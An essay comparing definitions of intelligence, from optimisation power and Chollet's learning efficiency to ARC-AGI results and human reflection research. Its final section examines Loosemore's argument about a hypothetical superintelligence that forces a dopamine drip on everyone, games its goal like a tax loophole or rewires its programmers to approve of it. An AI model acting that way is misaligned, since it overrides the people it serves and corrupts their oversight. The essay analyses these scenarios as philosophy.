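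Optimisation power can measure how well someone steered an outcome only once we know what they wanted. If Alice likes pepperoni and hates pineapple, and Bob has the opposite tastes, a pineapple pizza is a failure for Alice and a success for Bob. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that much of the skill of steering may be the same whatever the goal, since an instructor can teach people to drive without knowing where they will want to go.

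They support the division with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which is roughly that an agent either pursues its goals inefficiently or acts as if it had probabilities for what might happen and a utility function over the outcomes. They illustrate inefficiency with Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes and decides that they are sour because he cannot reach them. If he later refuses to pay a rabbit a small price to fetch them, he has either wasted the jump or missed a bargain.

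Prediction and steering are hard to separate in practice. Predicting well may require designing an experiment, and an experimenter who finds halfway through that she needs stronger magnets has to change her plan. Even choosing what to think about next is a kind of steering.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that good predictors converge, because there is only one reality to predict, while agents that are good at steering can pursue entirely different goals. Their account accommodates self-correction, since an agent that never notices its mistakes will predict badly, but it does not allow for a mistaken final goal. The theorem does not establish that final goals cannot be mistaken, because it allows any consistent utility function without showing that all of them are equally reasonable. Yudkowsky and Soares treat accuracy as objective and goodness as one possible goal among many, whereas people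 who favour the reflective definition often think that an intelligent mind could discover that its goal was not worth pursuing.

They do not insist on the word. "Words are just words," they write, and they have no objection to other definitions in other contexts.

A later LessWrong post, *"Intelligence" → "Relentless, Creative Resourcefulness"*, suggests replacing the word in discussions of AI takeover. Its author, Ray, defines relentlessness as continuing to try after failing, resourcefulness as finding many possible resources and using them in unusual ways, and creativity as seeing a situation in an entirely new way. The phrase builds on the investor Paul Graham's advice that company founders should be "relentlessly resourceful". Ray suggests the change because a system can do difficult intellectual work without these qualities, by knowing a great deal and matching patterns well. He hopes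 that people might get useful work from such systems at less risk.

Commenters replied that persistence is the easy part, because a program can always try again. They thought language models more often lacked discernment, the ability to judge which attempts deserve more effort, and could get stuck repeating increasingly hopeless ones. One of Ray's own stories illustrates a similar point. In a cinema that was too loud, he began planning how to change the whole industry, then realised he could ask the staff to turn the volume down, which they did. Discernment is a form of reflection on means, so it is useful even if intelligence is defined only by results.

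### A gold wand and a thermostat

In an online exchange about AI, a critic of Yudkowsky's definition imagined a magic wand that turns every solid object it touches into gold, in every environment, whatever anyone does to prevent it. Very few of the possible arrangements of a teapot's matter are gold, so the wand exerts enormous optimisation power. The critic thought the wand was obviously not intelligent.

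Dividing by resources makes the problem worse, because the wand seems to use no resources. The usual reply is that the wand isn't general because it can do only one thing, but the critic answered that the same is true of a paperclip maximiser. The two are limited in different ways. To make paperclips on a large scale, a machine would have to solve many different problems, such as finding ore, designing factories and dealing with people who object. The wand solves no problems on the way to gold, and if someone leaves it in a drawer, nothing turns to gold. "Cross-domain" therefore has to mean solving a wide range of problems, and working in many places or having many final goals isn't enough.

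*Measuring Optimization Power* contains another reply. If a coin always lands heads, we gain nothing by saying it wants to, because "it always lands heads" is simpler and predicts just as much. The same applies to the wand, because "it turns what it touches into gold" describes everything it does.

A thermostat is harder to dismiss. Suppose a room could settle at any of 32 whole-number temperatures with equal probability, and the thermostat keeps it at 20 degrees. That is 5 bits of steering, and the thermostat manages it on cold nights, with a window open or during a crowded party. Someone who has never looked inside it could predict the temperature very well by assuming that it aims at 20 degrees. An engineer's rule, that it turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it, is just as short and predicts more. For example, it predicts that the room will get cold if someone holds a lit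 match under the sensor.

By Yudkowsky's test, the thermostat is an optimiser to the puzzled visitor but not to the engineer. He accepts that the test depends on what the observer knows, and adds that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict human beings from the workings of their brains, without mentioning their goals. Such a mind would not need to call us optimisers, but we would be just as intelligent. We can therefore use the test to decide when it is useful to talk about goals, but we need something else to judge how intelligent a system is. Generality is a better measure of that. The thermostat handles one quantity with one switch, and the match defeats it, so it scores very low, though not zero.

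### Natural selection

Natural selection is an optimiser in the sense used here, even though it has no mind, because it reliably keeps whatever helps organisms to reproduce. It is also general, having produced wings, eyes, venom and the beaver's instinct to build dams. Most people would still hesitate to call it intelligent, and neither a shortage of bits nor a narrow range explains why.

Yudkowsky relies on efficiency instead. Natural selection tests designs on real organisms, which live or die, over billions of years. An engineer can rule out thousands of designs without building any, because she understands what they have in common. That is why he calls evolution stupid by human standards, "even though we can't yet build a butterfly". He thinks human engineers would do far better given the same time and as many experiments.

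He also says that not every evolutionary change is optimisation. One version of a gene can displace a second, the second a third, and the third the first. A population in this cycle keeps changing without getting closer to anything.

Efficiency gives the right ranking here, but it can give the wrong one in other cases. One reader imagined a supercomputer that thinks like a third grader and a phone that thinks like a second grader with a thousandth of the resources. The phone is much more efficient, but most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent. Legg and Hutter left resources out of their measure for a similar reason. Comparing systems only when their resources are equal avoids misranking the phone, but then we can't rank the two until we know what the phone could do with the supercomputer's resources.

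### A dictator who gets what he wants

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once told someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) concludes that he had basically defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He grants that these leaders are competent and clever, but says that people don't imagine a superintelligence as "Trump, but more so".

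Patel considers defining intelligence more narrowly, as something like skill with abstract concepts. He notes that the most powerful people are not the most skilled at this, and suspects that extreme power may correlate less with this skill than with height. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning. He argues that power in the real world comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Trump, for example, is powerful because the US government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people regard that government as legitimate.

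Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that IQ is only modestly related to income among individuals but strongly related to how well nations do. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but a Britain with many people like him built a global empire. Patel accepts that an AI could have a politician's drives and skills, but he argues that developers are making AI systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, which is not strongly linked to power. He therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and does not expect a single AI to outthink the world.

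Patel's readers raised two good objections. One asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If not, intelligence may still be an important cause of power, even though charisma, ambition and a taste for risk also matter. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* adds that charisma draws on mental abilities that people tend not to count as intelligence, so politicians may be smarter than they seem. Another reader argued that Patel's account of groups could make AI more worrying. Thousands of nearly identical copies of one system could cooperate without first having to build trust, and the same system could combine a physicist's understanding of theory with a politician's understanding of people. Both objections concern how an AI might gain power, and neither shows that power and intelligence are the same thing.

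In 2008, Hanson asked Yudkowsky what distinguishes intelligence from wealth and power, "which also allow people to achieve apriori unlikely goals". Another reader suggested that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, since someone who buys a phone is paying for the work of clever engineers. Yudkowsky answered that the difference is efficiency. A better general can win with fewer troops, and if two equally intelligent sides have different resources, the one with more will usually win. A dictator who gets his way with a secret police and a large army may have used them badly.

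This answer works for a ruler who inherited his position, but less well for Stalin, a cobbler's son who started with very little. Early in his career he had to win loyal followers, which took skill. Later they were a resource he used to get other things. We ignore that skill if we count his followers only as a resource, but counting them only as an achievement gives him credit for everything they did afterwards.

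Luck makes the problem harder. Thousands of revolutionaries wanted power, and one of them was likely to get it, just as someone usually wins a lottery. To find out how much of Stalin's success was skill, we would have to rerun his career many times from the same position. Legg and Hutter's measure does this in principle, because it averages over chance and gives every agent the same start in each environment. Patel's argument is therefore stronger against the short verbal definition than against the formula.

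### Which amendments work

The table shows how each amendment changes the verdict on the four cases.

| | Requiring many domains | Counting resources | Counting earlier optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold wand | Excludes it | Makes it look better | Credits its maker, if it had one |
| Thermostat | Leaves it a tiny score | Changes little, since it is cheap to run | Credits its designers |
| Natural selection | Changes little | Lowers its score greatly | Changes little, since nobody designed it |
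| Dictator | Depends on whether his experts' skills count as his | Lowers his score if his followers count as a resource | Credits those who built the state he took over |

Counting earlier optimisation is the least reliable of the three amendments. It explains why a calculator deserves little credit for finding square roots, but Deep Blue's programmers could not have beaten Kasparov, so they cannot take all the credit for its moves. Human brains are also the product of billions of years of natural selection, and if we divided a person's achievements by all that earlier work, nobody would seem intelligent. The amendment is more useful for deciding whether a solution was worked out on the spot or built in beforehand.

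Requiring success in many domains still does not exclude the dictator, because he can order engineers to build a bridge and doctors to cure him. If we count the engineers as part of him, we are measuring the intelligence of a whole state. If we count them as a resource, we need a way to compare ten thousand engineers with an army or a fortune, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky found one.

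## Solving unfamiliar problems

A dictator with good engineers and doctors can get bridges built and cures developed without learning any engineering or medicine. Whether his intelligence is general depends on which of three meanings of "general" is used.

Generality can mean three things. One is breadth, the variety of tasks a system can already do. Another is the ability to learn new tasks. A new hotel worker who knows nothing about the trade but masters a different job every week is general in this sense, even though she can do very little on her first morning. The third is a single underlying capacity that explains success at many tasks. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that one factor, *g*, underlies all the results. A program with a thousand separate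 modules for a thousand tasks would have breadth but neither of the other two kinds of generality.

The goal-achievement definition requires breadth, because it counts success across many environments. It also requires some learning, since an agent usually can't know in advance which environment it will face. It doesn't require a single underlying capacity, because Legg and Hutter's score adds up results regardless of how they were produced. The reflective definition strictly requires none of these. A mind that knew only about gardening could still ask whether gardening was worth doing. But when Müller and Cannon include reflection on goals in "general intelligence", they treat choosing goals as one more problem that a broad enough mind can take up.

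### Why skill is not enough

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that learning is central to intelligence, but that AI researchers have mostly measured skill. He argues that a developer can increase a system's skill as much as she likes without making it more intelligent, either by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or by supplying more training data. OpenAI Five, for example, practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Within days of its release to the public, players who were not champions had found strategies that reliably beat it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

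Chollet thinks people overrate such systems because they infer general ability from a single skill, which works well with humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, and can probably learn other things. A program may have reached the same level by a method that is useless for anything else. When an engineer writes a program that solves one kind of puzzle, the intelligence is in the engineer, who could have solved many other kinds.

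He therefore defines a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", allowing for what it knew beforehand, how much it practised and how far the test differed from the practice. Without its weights and some technical detail, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are the useful knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the useful information it receives during practice. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the practice material did not supply.

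Suppose three systems each sort 90 out of 100 new parcels correctly by an unstated rule. The task is equally difficult for all three, and the amounts of information below are in made-up units.

| | Priors | Experience | Score | Score ÷ (priors + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 10 | 10 | 90 | 4.5 |
| Heavily trained system | 10 | 890 | 90 | 0.1 |
| System with most of the rule built in | 90 | 0 | 90 | 1 |

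A manager who only wants parcels sorted has no reason to prefer one of the three systems to another. But if the sorting rule changes, the one that learns quickly will need a few more examples, the second will need a great many, and the third will need its programmer to change it.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small model from scratch in an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles. It outscored many large language models, which had learned from vastly more data. By Chollet's standard, that counts in the small model's favour. But the practice puzzles contained every concept that the test required, so the generalisation difficulty was modest. The model also can't do anything except these puzzles.

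Chollet's definition applies only to a stated scope of tasks, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all intelligence on an absolute scale. He compares human intelligence to physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at running, swimming and throwing, so a statistician would find a general factor of fitness, yet no athlete could survive on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule of always going to the farthest point next.

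*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" can be reduced to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chollet would not object much, since he says that other definitions may be valid in other contexts and that he wants one researchers can use. Chollet's formula is hard to use because it measures information by the length of programs and so needs a reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's does. For practical use, he substituted a set of puzzles.

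### The ARC puzzles

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule, such as filling in every enclosed shape, turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers does not help. The puzzles contain no words, arrows or other learned symbols. They require only the knowledge psychologists think infants start with, such as that objects persist and that some things act on purpose. People and machines should therefore begin with roughly the same prior knowledge.

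*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives the history of the scores. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests and an annual competition. The 2020 winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying a huge number of ways to combine hand-written operations. In 2024, a system that trained itself briefly during the test got the best competition score, 53.5%. Large language models did badly until companies built versions that reason at length before answering.

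ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the earlier set. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, scored 3%. That year's competition winner reached 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner in December 2026 scored 91.25% and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

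These scores may overstate how efficiently the systems learn. A company can have a model invent puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The foundation believes that leading models have had a lot of ARC-like practice, whether or not anyone intended it. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of plain numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor ARC. In the parcel example, a model like this is closer to the second row than to the first.

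### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, has a few keys, and must work out the controls, the rules and the goal without instructions. The hidden games differ in kind from the published ones, which makes practice less useful. The designers rejected any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

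The score depends on how few actions a player takes, compared with a fairly good human first attempt:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human needed 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. The test therefore penalises a system that finds the answer by trying everything, but it doesn't limit how long the AI can reason between moves. Later levels count for more.

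The best score at launch was 0.5%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best official score in July was 7.78%. In September, a new OpenAI model reached 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on a second one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The results in the last three rows of the table come from Faisal's December article.

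| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | Setup that keeps earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The two setups use different harnesses, meaning the software that passes the game to the model and handles its memory. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already found that this made a large difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's scores.

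Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, correctly attributes the difference in scores to the software, but the adapter contains no knowledge of the games. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move and had only her notes would also play worse than usual. Some harnesses do contain strategies that people worked out for these games, and Chollet's complaint about skill supplied by developers applies to those. A Duke University harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The standard score is useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but the adapter score better indicates what the whole system can learn.

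### What a perfect score means

GPT-6.2 Astra can work out the rules and aim of a game it has never seen in about as few moves as a capable person. Its predecessor already used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that it did this by writing compact rules for how each game worked and using them to plan. This is learning in the ordinary sense, and hard to explain as the recall of stored answers.

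"Humans can solve 100%" means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, which was the foundation's condition for accepting a game. No single person had to finish them all, and a typical member of the public would score below 100%.

By Chollet's own definition, though, the score is incomplete. It counts the actions a system takes in a new game but not its earlier training, and current models start with far more knowledge than infants do. It also leaves out the cost of thinking. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas the foundation paid its human testers at most about $20 a game. A system can therefore match people in the number of actions it takes while relying on much more prior knowledge and costing much more per game.

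The scope is also narrow. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about language models, called the September result impressive but not proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He suspected the model would do best where a computer can check the answer and have many problems with open-ended, real-world tasks. The foundation evidently sees more to test as well, since according to Faisal it plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

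The competition entries also provide evidence about whether one capacity explains success. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the competition's public leaderboards, using an openly available model on limited hardware. In the games, its agents keep files of the rules they have confirmed and the guesses they have ruled out. Frieder attributes the scores to many design and training choices working together rather than to any single component. Chollet would give some of the credit to the human who made those choices.

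### Brilliant and foolish at once

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that general intelligence is a single quantity. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. This is close to the goal-achievement definition, but they argue that there are many kinds of goals and environments and no principled way to weigh one against another. A system strong in language can therefore rank above or below one strong in vision, depending on the weights, just as the choice of reference machine can reverse a ranking under Legg and Hutter's formula.

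Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-like patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and the patterns they expect from AI "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence may far exceed people at one task and fail at another that a child finds easy. Image-recognition programs, for example, can label photographs very accurately and then misidentify one after a change that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel dispute critics' claim that such errors prove the programs understand nothing. They point out that people fall for optical illusions, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. They also cite research showing that the programs respond consistently to real features of the image that humans can't see.

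Other researchers describe the same unevenness. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ability inversion" for a model that does well on advanced reasoning but is unreliable at counting. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that how hard an ARC puzzle is for people does not predict how hard it is for AI.

On this view, we cannot conclude that a system is stupid from one ridiculous mistake, or that it could run a school from a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. The argument against a single scale is weaker when one system beats another at everything anyone cares about, because it then ranks higher however the abilities are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this is unlikely to happen between AI and people, whose minds work so differently. They may be right, but particular gaps can close quickly. *ARC Prize 2025*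 (2026) describes every version of ARC as meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", and the third version stayed hard for about six months.

The paperclip maximiser would be an extreme case of strange intelligence because it would be superb at engineering but have a goal that is absurd by human standards. If abilities can vary this much within one system, the absurd goal is not evidence that it would be bad at anything else.

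### Scoring AI against a human profile

A test can cover the whole range of human mental abilities instead of just one. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities. The test covers ten areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, vision and long-term memory, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with almost no points for storing new long-term memories.

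The ten separate scores are more informative than their total. A system could get 90% without being able to form lasting memories, although a person in that condition could hardly hold a job. Weighting the scores equally is also a choice, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection applies to the total but not to the separate scores.

The contents of the profile are also a choice. None of its ten areas covers whether a system questions its own aims. Fang and colleagues also draw on research on human thinking, but their 14 areas include moral reasoning and metacognition (monitoring and regulating one's own thinking). A system might therefore do better on one list than the other because only one includes reflection.

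### Finding a goal and judging it

One of the four abilities ARC-AGI-3 examines is "goal-setting", which in its games means discovering the winning condition the designer has chosen. This does not test reflection on aims, since the standard prompt already tells the model that its goal is to win. A player who decided that winning was pointless would just score lower, as with Legg and Hutter's formula. Chollet's theory also takes the system's goal as given. He assumes the system is trying to become skilled at the task, and writes, "We do not attempt to model why the IS should pursue this goal" ("IS" stands for "intelligent system").

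A machine could be general in all three senses and still never question its final goal. Imagine two machines with the same skills, speed of learning and underlying capacity. Both design bridges equally well, but only one ever considers whether its final goal is worth pursuing. The other, whose goal is to make paperclips, might still be able to write an excellent essay on whether paperclips are worth making, if someone asked for one, and then continue making them. So even if evaluating a final goal counts as a problem, the machine that never evaluates its own doesn't necessarily have less breadth.

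## Noticing and correcting one's own errors

A machine that never judges its final goal can still be very good at catching its own mistakes. Self-correction covers at least three abilities: correcting one's reasoning, changing one's method or view of the problem, and revising one's final goals.

In *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) give an example that helps to separate reflection from effective pursuit of goals. An imaginary one-armed robot is told to put all the leftovers on a counter into the refrigerator. For each item, it opens the door, fetches the item, puts it inside and closes the door, so eight containers take 32 actions. When its instructor tells it to do better, the robot recalls what it did and notices that it keeps closing the door only to open it again. It learns to leave the door open while anything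 remains on the counter. The job now takes 18 actions: one to open the door, one to close it and two for each container.

A robot can change its method or correct its reasoning without changing what it is trying to do. If it counts seven containers, then finds an eighth behind the kettle and changes its count, it has corrected its reasoning.

Suppose that storing leftovers is the robot's final goal, but it stops when it notices that nobody in the house eats them. If it stops because it wants to feed the household, storing leftovers was an instrumental goal all along. To revise a final goal, the robot would have to judge that goal by a standard it was not already pursuing.

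We can test which abilities depend on the goal by giving the robot a different one, such as throwing all the leftovers away. An accurate count still helps, and so does leaving the lid of the bin open. For almost any goal, an agent that can correct its reasoning and methods will do better than one that can't, even though checking takes time it could spend on the task. The few exceptions include an agent whose final goal is never to change its mind. The goal-achievement definition already counts both kinds of correction as part of intelligence, but not the ability to decide that leftovers aren't worth storing. The two definitions differ only over whether revising final goals counts, unless the physicist David Deutsch is right that a mind cannot think creatively without the freedom to choose its aims.

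An agent can also value good thinking for its own sake. In *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, Conway-Smith (2026) distinguishes regulating one's thoughts to complete an outside task from regulating them as an end in itself, as a meditator might. A paperclip maximiser would regulate its thoughts only to make more paperclips. It would stop checking its reasoning when another check was likely to reduce the total number of paperclips, whereas a mind that loved truth might continue. The maximiser could be just as skilled at checking, but it would have less reason to do it.

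### The wasp at the burrow

Hofstadter thought that intelligence can "jump out of the task" it is performing. He later made the digger wasp *Sphex* famous as a creature that supposedly lacks this ability. He took the example from Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who wrote popular books about the brain.

In Wooldridge's version, the wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. An experimenter did this forty times, and she never pulled the cricket straight in. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks thoughtful but is mechanical.

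Like the wasp, a paperclip maximiser does the same thing forever, but it isn't sphexish, because it can change its method. If its wire kept disappearing, it would find out why and do something about it. The wasp in the story lacks this ability. If she kept checking her burrow, she would never feed her young, so she would score badly on the goal-achievement definition as well.

Real wasps are less rigid than the story suggests. In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the experiment to the French naturalist Henri Fabre and found that its results had been mixed from the start. The table lists the main results.

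| Observer | Wasps | What happened when the prey was moved |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | Yellow-winged *Sphex*, first colony | They kept repeating the check, one of them forty times |
| Fabre, 1879 | Same species, another colony | After a few trials they pulled the cricket straight in |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, 1900 | One American *Sphex* | On three days she broke out after four, four and seven repeats |
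| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | They repeated the check up to twenty times, then broke out |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | They broke out after three or four repeats at most |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 American *Sphex* | Twelve repeated the check all fifteen times, ten broke out, five gave up looking for the prey and four did not finish for other reasons |

The repeated visit may also be useful. Walter Teschner pointed out that some wasps go into the burrow to turn round, so that they can come out head first and grab the prey. Jane Brockmann thought repositioning the prey each time was a sensible precaution, because prey can get stuck if the wasp pulls it in the wrong way. Teschner also watched a wasp on a steep slope fail six times to grab her caterpillar before it slid away. On the seventh attempt she held it by the middle, braked it with her legs while she turned,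 and got it in. She changed her method, but nothing in these observations suggests that a wasp ever reconsiders whether to feed her young.

Keijzer thinks the story reveals more about people than about wasps. Wooldridge's likely source, a 1931 book called *The Science of Life*, mentioned the Peckhams' contrary result in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' result, and for decades Hofstadter, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and many others repeated his version to illustrate a failure to check, though few of them checked the story itself.

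### Clever people who don't check

The psychologist Keith Stanovich distinguishes the algorithmic mind from the reflective mind. The algorithmic mind is a person's computing power, such as how much she can hold in her head and how quickly she can work through it. Intelligence tests mostly measure this power. The reflective mind consists of her goals, beliefs and habits of thought, and it determines when she pauses to use that power. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* draws much the same distinction between ability and disposition. A person has to be willing to think a problem through to make full use of her ability, but trying harder helps her little if she lacks the ability.

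The usual test of this disposition is the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. The arithmetic is easy for most adults, so the difficulty is in noticing that the first answer needs checking.

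According to *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills*, Maggie Toplak, Richard West and Stanovich found that this short test predicted rational answers on other reasoning tasks better than cognitive ability did. In *"Dysrationalia" Among University Students*, Erceg, Galić and Bubić (2019) studied beliefs with little evidence behind them in 159 students. Rational thinking and self-control predicted who held these beliefs, but intelligence did not. However, university students probably differ less in intelligence than the general population, so a study of this size could easily miss a modest effect.

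Reflection does not always remove an error. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* examined judgements that require people to consider how common something is. Reflection scores predicted the average error, with a standardised coefficient of −0.26, but fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about new problems) did not. The least reflective group had an average error of −0.66, compared with −11.9 for the most reflective, because the less reflective people made mistakes in both directions that largely cancelled out. The more reflective people were closer to the right answer overall, but their mistakes tended to go in the same direction.

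### Taking one's own side

Myside bias is the tendency to produce and judge evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. Stanovich and Toplak (2023) report in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* that almost every bias they studied in their early work was related to intelligence, and that people who score as more open-minded tend to show less of most biases, but myside bias is an exception.

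In an experiment that Stanovich and West published in 2008, some American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistics about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and about 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with high scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, favoured their own country's car about as much as students with lower scores did.

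Other studies asked people to write arguments for and against their own position on a public issue. People wrote more arguments in favour, but Stanovich and Toplak report that the size of the imbalance was unrelated to how open-minded or dogmatic they were, or how much they enjoyed thinking. A further study compared two thinking styles with both the arguments people produced and how they evaluated evidence, and none of the four correlations was statistically significant. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* describes similar findings but also notes that research on analytic thinking and myside bias has produced contradictory results.

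This is a problem for the view that the reflective mind is a single ability, which implies that open-minded people should give the other side a fair hearing. *Metareasoning* discusses one possible explanation, that people fail to notice that there are other beliefs to consider. A person might then be willing to correct herself but never notice an occasion to do so. The questionnaires may also contribute to the discrepancy, since they record how people describe their own thinking.

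A critic of this research argues in *Overemphasized "g"* that measures of bias must first meet the standards of intelligence research. They should give consistent results when repeated and correlate well with one another. An unreliable test will correlate weakly with everything, including intelligence, so a low correlation may show only that the test is poor. This objection is weaker against the Cognitive Reflection Test, which did predict other results.

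Computing power and self-correction seem to be partly separate abilities in people. This is a good reason to measure them separately, but a weaker reason to define intelligence as reflection and self-correction, because people who miss their own errors usually also do worse at getting what they want. None of these studies measured whether people could revise their final goals.

### Too foolish to be dangerous?

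In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) used self-correction to argue that one kind of dangerous machine could not exist. In the scenario he criticizes, engineers build a superintelligent machine to make people happy, and it decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure. We would question the sanity of a person who suggested this, and Loosemore finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent when it has the same idea.

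His argument has five premises. The fourth and fifth appear in a longer version that Loosemore published in July of the same year.

1. A superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong. Many of its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be inaccurate, and it often has to stop searching before it has considered everything.
2. The protests of its programmers, and what it knows about people, are overwhelming evidence that the drip plan is the result of such an error.
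3. The machine in the story carries out the plan regardless, so it must treat its own conclusions as beyond question.
4. A machine that ignored such strong evidence about the drip would probably have ignored strong evidence on many earlier occasions.
5. A machine that kept doing this would never have become superintelligent.

If all five premises are true, no machine could be clever enough to force the drip on everyone and still foolish enough to choose to do so. Loosemore calls the attitude in the third premise the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He objects only that the machine knows it makes mistakes but acts as if it didn't, and he says his argument does not assume the machine shares human values. He also accuses Legg and Hutter of replacing the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" with one that covers such a machine.

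Defenders of the story had already answered an earlier version of this argument online. They replied that a machine might know what its designers meant and still not have that as its goal. A tax adviser can read the law correctly, know that legislators never intended a loophole, and still use it for her client. Similarly, a machine whose goal is to produce as much of some measurable pleasure as possible can agree with its programmers that they meant something richer, without changing its goal.

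This reply undermines the second premise. The protests show that the programmers made a mistake in setting the goal, not that the machine made one in working out how to achieve it. The third premise then fails too, because the machine can carry out the plan without believing it is infallible. It could be as humble as anyone about its beliefs, and would drop the drip at once if a different drug worked better. Knowing that one makes mistakes is a reason to recheck a plan, but it is a reason to recheck a final goal only if the goal could be mistaken about something.

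Loosemore can answer that the people who tell the story describe a machine that sincerely wants to make humans happy. Its instructions could also require it to consult the programmers before acting. Yudkowsky had suggested that a machine designed to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains to approve of everything it did. Loosemore asks why it would do that without consulting them first. It would skip the consultation only if its designers had ranked efficiency above everything else, and he sees no reason why they should.

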